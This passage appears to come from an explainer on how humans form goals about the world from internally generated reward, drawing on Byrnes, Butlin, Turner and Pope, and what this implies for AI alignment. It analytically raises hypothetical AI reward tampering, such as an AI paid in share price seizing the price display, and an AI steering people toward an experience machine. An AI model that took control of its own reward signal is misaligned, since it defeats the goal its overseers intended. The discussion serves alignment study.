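To explain social drives, Byrnes proposes innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people, which together switch on a signal for "thinking of a person". That signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is then probably the other person's, so the steering subsystem can respond to it as theirs. A friend's pleasure is rewarding, while an enemy's is unpleasant. Because the other person is often looking back at such moments, the same circuit would also make it rewarding to be liked. *Social drives 1* calls two of the resulting rewards sympathy reward and approval reward.

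Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learned predictors but much less confident about the social circuits, which he calls speculative and at best oversimplified. The latest version of the work, from May 2026, is still a sketch. If he is right, the answer is between Turner's first and third possibilities, because genes can't specify the concept of a friend but can set up conditions in which a predictor learns to pick it out.

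### Who computes the reward?

In the examples of the report card and the spider, the brain generates the reward itself, which weakens the analogy with an AI in front of a camera. In standard reinforcement learning, reward comes from outside the agent, as when a person presses a button. Andrew Barto, a founder of the field, pointed out that animals receive no such signal from outside. Butlin explains in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that an organism has to infer from what it perceives how rewarding its situation is, and then generate the signal itself. The textbook "agent" therefore corresponds to only a small part of the brain, and the rest of the brain makes up much of the textbook "environment".

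A person's reward can therefore depend on what they believe. Suppose someone enjoys looking at a bowl of apricots and then hears that they are wax. The bowl looks the same, but the pleasure fades, and that disappointment can train them. The grader in the earlier apricot example had no access to what the agent knew, whereas the grader in people draws on the learner's own world model, much as Prasad and colleagues' reward probes drew on a language model's knowledge. So human learning is a poor example of a training signal that leaves out the hidden fact entirely. The signal leaves out only facts that the person has no evidence about or that the innate and learned graders don't respond to.

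Because the brain makes reward internally, direct stimulation can trigger it, as the electrode experiments showed. Butlin notes that if people's deepest values are whatever their reward system responds to, such stimulation would count as a life of high reward. He raises this because some researchers want AI systems to learn what people value and then promote it. A system that took people's reward as its target might offer them something like Nozick's experience machine.

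He also doubts that people have a single reward function. Several learning systems in the brain may use different ones, and reinforcement learning may be the wrong model of how people choose. If so, the step from crude reward to goals about the world is less well defined than Turner and Pope suggest. Some human rewards may also not be crude in the sense their argument requires. Psychologists have long observed that people enjoy learning for its own sake, and one explanation is that progress in learning is rewarding. An agent with such a reward has a reason to keep observing the real world, like Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent.

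### From people to AI systems

Perhaps people leave their reward alone only because they can't get at it. Few have an electrode, drugs wear off and damage the body, and other people interfere. A powerful AI might have none of these limits. For example, an AI that runs a company, with the share price as its reward, might do the job well until it could take over the price display. The woman with the thalamic electrode shows that easy access to reward can overwhelm a person's other goals. But she first received the stimulation for a medical reason, and it then strengthened her wish for more. People's answers about the experience machine suggest that many who have never felt such stimulation wouldn't seek it out.

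Limited power may also explain some of people's kindness. Most people live among others about as strong as they are, and anyone can fall ill and need help, so supporting rules that protect the weak is in their interest. We can't safely expect the same concern from someone who had been able to crush all opposition since childhood. Pope and others reply that parents love children who are completely in their power, and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals that can do nothing for them. Pope adds that people vary a great deal in kindness. Picking the kindest of 1,000 people takes only about 10 bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so he thinks there is room to go further. The variation shows that the human learning process can produce more kindness than it usually does, but not that the trend continues far beyond the kindest person alive or survives a large increase in power.

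The human case is relevant to AI mainly as proof that a system receiving only sensory signals can come to pursue states of the world it will never sense. People do this when they provide for their family's welfare after their own death. Any argument that learning from observations can produce only goals about observations must therefore be wrong, or must rely on some difference between brains and artificial networks. Such differences include reward that responds to beliefs, innate drives that nobody fully understands, and a childhood among people who talk about what matters.

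The human case doesn't show how to choose the goal. Natural selection didn't produce people who put descendants first. Parents have much more control over a child's early experience than genes do, and they still can't rely on a child to share their religion or take over the farm. A developer who copied the process might get a system that cares about the wrong things in the world. Training on one chosen thing wouldn't solve this. A system rewarded only for apricots might want nothing else, but it would probably learn little besides fetching apricots. The varied tasks needed to make it generally capable would give it other motives.

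A more specific plan would be to copy the human social drives, for example by giving an AI something like the human reward for approval, which Byrnes has considered. In a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he wrote that he has strong concerns that this would not work for an AI with general intelligence, though he has no proof that it can't.
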